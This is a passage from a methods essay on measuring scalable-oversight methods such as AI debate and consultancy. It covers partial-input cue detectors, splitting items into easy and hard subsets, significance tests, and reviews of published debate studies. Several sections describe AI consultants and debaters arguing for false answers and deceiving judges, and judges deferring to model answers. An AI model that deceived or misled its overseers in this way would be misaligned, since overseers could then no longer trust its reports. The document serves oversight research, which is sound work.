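In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. With the larger judge, debate's lead over consultancy shrank by three quarters because the consultancy score rose while the debate score barely changed. A simpler prompt for the smaller judge also raised its consultancy score, to 0.774, and roughly halved the lead. A cue that raised the judge's score without debate could shrink the lead in the same way, and readers who saw only the lead couldn't tell whether a cue was responsible.

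When accuracy is near 100%, the comparison between subsets can also depend on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as the share of errors removed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.9% to 96.0%. GPT-5.2 gained more points, but debate removed a larger share of Gemini 3 Flash's errors (43%, compared with 37%). The easy subset usually starts closer to 100% than the hard one, so researchers should choose a measure before comparing the two subsets' gains.

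### Cues in the help itself

Debates and critiques can contain cues of their own. Developers train most language models to be honest, so a model may argue badly when it has to defend a false answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that judges did better when AI consultants argued for the wrong answer, because the models struggled to defend it. Kenton and colleagues also warn that honesty training may hamper a dishonest debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, the researchers told each debater to stick to a consistent line, since two truthful models might otherwise converge on the same position.

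Advocates of debate expect lies to be harder to defend, so a weak argument can be legitimate evidence that a claim is false. But if the argument is weak only because the model tends to avoid lying, the overseer will lose her advantage when she faces a model without that tendency.

Splitting the items does not reveal this problem. The detector has no access to the debates, so reluctant arguments are as likely to occur on hard items as on easy ones, and they raise the gain on both. A researcher can check for them by training another detector on the debates, with the quotations and the names of the answers removed. If that detector can identify which side is defending the correct answer, part of the gain on hard items may come from the debaters' manner.

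Quotation tools could also give overseers a cue. In Kenton and colleagues' reading tasks, a program marks each quoted passage as verified if it occurs in the article, so an overseer could favour the side with more verified passages. Kenton and colleagues note that in an earlier study on the same kind of task, quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together.

### Testing the gains

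Each item has one verdict without the method and one with it, and the analysis should keep the two together. Items on which both verdicts are right or both are wrong contribute nothing to the gain. It depends only on the items that change:

gain = (items that become right − items that become wrong) / all items

McNemar's test asks whether the two kinds of change are equally common. Suppose method B corrects the overseer on 20% of the hard items and misleads her on 10%:

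| Hard items | Become right | Become wrong | Gain | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 30 | 10 points | 3.9 to 16.1 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 10 points | −0.6 to 20.6 | 0.07 |

A study would detect a true gain of this kind about 89% of the time with 300 hard items and about 45% of the time with 100. To have an 80% chance, it would need about 230 hard items, or 780 items in all if the detector scores 70%. A task of 128 questions, the size Kenton and colleagues used, would have about 38 hard items and an interval of 17 points on either side of the gain.

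With human overseers, different people have to give the two verdicts on each item. If those verdicts were unrelated, they would differ on 46% of items instead of 30%, and the interval for 300 items would widen to 2.4 to 17.6 points.

#### Comparing two gains

A common mistake is to compare two gains by checking which is statistically significant. Suppose a test has 233 easy items (with cues) and 100 hard items (without), and method B gains 10 points on both subsets. The gain is significant on the easy items, where its confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 16.9 points, but not on the hard items, where the interval includes zero. A researcher who compared only significance would conclude that method B works only where there are cues, even though the two gains are equal.

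The correct test is of the difference between the gains. The easy and hard subsets contain different items, so their errors are independent and combine as follows:

standard error of the difference = √(easy standard error² + hard standard error²)

Here the difference is 0, with an interval of about 13 points on either side, so the study doesn't show whether the method works better on easy items.

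Comparing two methods on the hard subset is simpler. Both gains are measured against the same unaided verdicts, so the baseline cancels out and McNemar's test can compare method A's verdicts directly with method B's.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* gives a good example of testing the difference between two changes in accuracy. Panels of seven AI judges discussed each debate before giving their final verdicts. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006) in panels made up of different models, and lowered it from 50.9% to 48.1% (p = 0.13) in panels of seven copies of one model. The difference between these changes was 8.9 points (p < 0.001). With three judges per panel, it was 4.1 points and not significant.

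When several verdicts concern the same item, treating them as independent makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Kenton and colleagues averaged each question's results over the two answer orders before calculating intervals. *Debate Helps Weak Judges* resampled whole problems with replacement 10,000 times, recalculating the difference in macro-F1 each time. The same procedure works for comparing items with and without detectable cues if the researcher samples separately within each subset. Questions about the same report should also be sampled together.

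### QuALITY and its hard subset

No published oversight experiment appears to have reported its gains separately for items that a partial-input detector gets right and items it gets wrong. Several debate experiments used the hard subset of *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), but that subset was selected differently. *QuALITY* is a reading test with four-option questions about stories and articles of about 5,000 tokens.

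Five people answered each question under a time limit. They first read the question and options, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to answer. A question counts as hard if most of the five got it wrong but readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer. Of the 6,737 questions, 3,360 were hard.

Because the quick readers had the whole text but little time, the hard subset excludes many questions that skimming can answer. It can still include questions whose options reveal the answer, which a partial-input detector could identify given unlimited time but no text. Pang and colleagues tested for this by training models on the questions and options alone. Their best model scored 43.3% on the full test and 38.2% on the hard questions, compared with 25% for guessing. If it could answer some questions and guessed the rest, it would score about 59% on hard questions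 with two options, the format most debate experiments use.

A crude rule of choosing the option with the most words in common with the article scored 26.6%, barely above chance. The hard questions may also have less certain labels. With unlimited time, a new group of readers matched the answer key on 89.1% of the hard questions in a sample and 97.0% of the easy ones.

#### Debates about the stories

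Early experiments with these questions found no gain from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew the text wrote an argument for a correct option and one for a wrong option, and judges who had not read it in full chose between them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. In both experiments, judges performed about as well without any arguments. The comparison with unaided judges was sound because it subtracts what judges can tell from the options and a quick look at the text.

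*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* compared debate with consultancy, using judges who could not read the story. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants (p = 0.04). They were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with AI consultants. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time, so part of debate's advantage comes from how often a lone dishonest expert misleads judges.

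The nearest thing to the proposed split is in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). The researchers trained a model to debate questions from QuALITY before a judge who could not see the story, and tested it on 433 other questions from the hard subset. They then asked an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend. It chose correctly on 66% of the questions, which they called easy, and wrongly on the rest, which they called hard:

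| What the judge gets | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Arguments for both answers, written separately | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Separate verdicts on each argument, then combined | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| An argument for one answer (consultancy) | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate led consultancy by 9.0 points in both subsets. The researchers reasonably take this as a sign that debate is not limited to simple questions. But the result provides little evidence about cues, because the model that sorted the questions had read the stories. The questions it got wrong were difficult for the debater, and they include some whose options might give the answer away. The sorter was also an early version of one of the debaters, so whatever misled it about a story may also have affected the debates about that story.

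A detector that isn't shown the stories could settle the matter. If it scored 59% on the 433 questions, the roughly 180 it got wrong would count as hard. If three in ten verdicts on those changed, a 9-point gain would have an interval from about 1 to 17 points, which barely excludes zero.

### Direct-answer baselines

Kenton and colleagues also had each judge answer every question directly, without debate or consultancy. In the reading tasks, each judge did this once with the article and once without it. Without the article, the judge sees only the question and two answers, so it is an untrained partial-input detector, and this baseline already includes any accuracy it gets from cues.

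Whether debate appeared to help depended on the baseline. Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. In the reading tasks, it also beat answering without the article, except with the weakest judge, Gemma7B, but every judge did better when it read the article itself. In tasks without an article, such as mathematics and logic, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1), and Gemma7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse with debate. Kenton and colleagues conclude that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

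Reusing the direct answers as the detector, by calling an item hard if the judge got it wrong alone, would guarantee an apparent gain on the hard items even if the oversight method did nothing. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on every item and answers twice, with no help. Its accuracy rises from 0% to 60% on the items it got wrong the first time and falls from 100% to 60% on the others.

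Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. Reading the debates behind newly *correct* verdicts would show whether the remark that persuaded the judge was about the evidence or about the wording.

### Wrong answers that nobody planted

*Debate Helps Weak Judges* avoids one source of cues by using the stronger model's own mistakes. A model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Nobody created the wrong solutions by altering correct ones, so the judge can't recognize them from a dataset builder's editing habits. The mistakes may still have a recognizable style, such as unusually long code or a missing explanation.

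The closest baseline is a judge that sees the problem and the proposed solution with no further argument. The researchers measured how the critic's opening changed the share of solutions that the judge accepted, separately for correct and wrong ones:

| Debater and judge | Change for correct solutions, in points | Change for wrong solutions, in points | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
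| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | 0.234 |

The last column shows a test of the difference between two subsets of items. Comparing gains on easy and hard items requires the same test. Debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the first three pairs, mostly by helping judges reject wrong solutions. Opus 4.5 is a partial exception. It rejected too many correct solutions without a critic, and its improvement over that baseline came mainly from accepting more of them.

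For the two pairs without a gain, the smallest effect the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.033 for gpt-oss and 0.046 for the smaller Qwen pair. So they claim only that debate did not add more than about 3 to 5 points.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The judges in the first three pairs ended up within three points of the critic's own score. This would also happen if the critic were better at spotting the style of a bad solution. Some evidence against that is that those judges worked through the solution themselves in at least 78% of the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed. A more direct check would be to test a detector given only the solutions, without the problems.

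### Beliefs before the debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments*, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with the correct general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Comparing each person's two answers controls for her knowledge and any cue she had already noticed in the statements, but not for a cue she notices only during the debate.

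The study reports p-values of 0.028 for the change with debate and 1.0 for the change with consultancy, but neither tests the 18.8-point difference between those changes. Comparing each person's change across the two methods would test it, and the study lists such a test among its methods. The final scores alone are less decisive, because the percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, which would put the 95% interval for the difference in final accuracy between about −6 and 24 points.

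When the five commercial models judged without an assigned belief, they scored between 85% and 93% before any debate, so debate could raise their accuracy by at most 7 to 15 points. They may have known the subjects, or the wording of the hand-written statements may have helped them. Comparing scores before and after debate can't separate these explanations.

The researchers also instructed judges to hold a true or false general belief. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the averages hardly moved, but the subsets did:

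| Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |
| Both | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48% |

Debate made this judge stick slightly more closely to its existing beliefs, whether true or false, while consultancy moved it away from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) similarly divided people by whether they held mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy in both groups, with a larger benefit for the mainstream group. These studies divide judges by belief rather than items by cue, but they show that an average gain can hide differences between subsets.

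### Deferring to the model

In *Confirmation bias*, participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75% of them correctly, so accepting every answer would have scored 75%. The researchers found no overall advantage for the methods they tested, but reading arguments for both answers helped participants when the model was wrong.

They also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On factual exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if people don't check the model's answers. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern is only suggestive.

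A comparison with blind acceptance therefore guards against giving a method credit for the model's accuracy. It does nothing about cues in the items, so it complements the split:

| Comparison | What it accounts for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The effect of hearing an argument at all | How well the judge would do alone |
| Direct answer without the document | Knowledge and cues the judge already uses | Cues that the method points out, and ceilings |
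| Direct answer with the document | How much the judge gains from reading for itself | Cues that raise this score too |
| The same person's earlier belief | That person's knowledge and the cues she has noticed | Cues she notices during the debate |
| Accepting the model's answer | Accuracy that comes from deferring | Cues in the items |
| Questions that quick readers miss | Many answers that skimming can find | Answers that the options give away |
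| Items that a partial-input detector misses | Cues the detector can find | Cues it can't find, and cues in the help |

### A model results table

A study of methods A and B could report its results as follows, with scores in percentages, gains in percentage points, and 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals are based on assumptions about how each method changes the overseer's verdicts. Method B changes 20% of her verdicts from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, on both kinds of item. Method A corrects all her errors on items with a cue. On items without one, it changes 10% of her verdicts from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong.

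| | Full test | Easy subset | Hard subset | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 700 | 300 | |
| Second detector, without the reports | 70.0 | 78.6 | 50.0 | |
| Overseer alone | 66.0 | 68.6 | 60.0 | |
| With method A | 76.0 | 82.9 | 60.0 | |
| With method B | 76.0 | 78.6 | 70.0 | |
| Gain from A | 10.0 (7.2 to 12.8) | 14.3 (10.9 to 17.7) | 0.0 (−5.1 to 5.1) | 14.3 (8.2 to 20.4) |
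| Gain from B | 10.0 (6.7 to 13.3) | 10.0 (6.0 to 14.0) | 10.0 (3.9 to 16.1) | 0.0 (−7.3 to 7.3) |
| B minus A | 0.0 (−3.0 to 3.0) | −4.3 (−7.7 to −0.9) | 10.0 (3.9 to 16.1) | −14.3 (−21.3 to −7.3) |

The last row also assumes that, among items without a cue, method B alone gives the right verdict on 20% and method A alone on 10%.

If the second detector scored 30% on the hard subset instead of 50%, a method could raise that score just by teaching the overseer to distrust a cue. The score on the easy subset would then probably fall, which is one reason to report both scores.

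A note under the table should give the first detector's input, its accuracy with an interval, and the share of planted cues it found. For verdicts on single answers, the table would show balanced accuracy and both error rates instead. The researchers should name the main comparison before collecting any verdicts. For these two methods, it would be "B minus A" on the hard subset, where method B leads by 10 points though the two methods tie on the full test.
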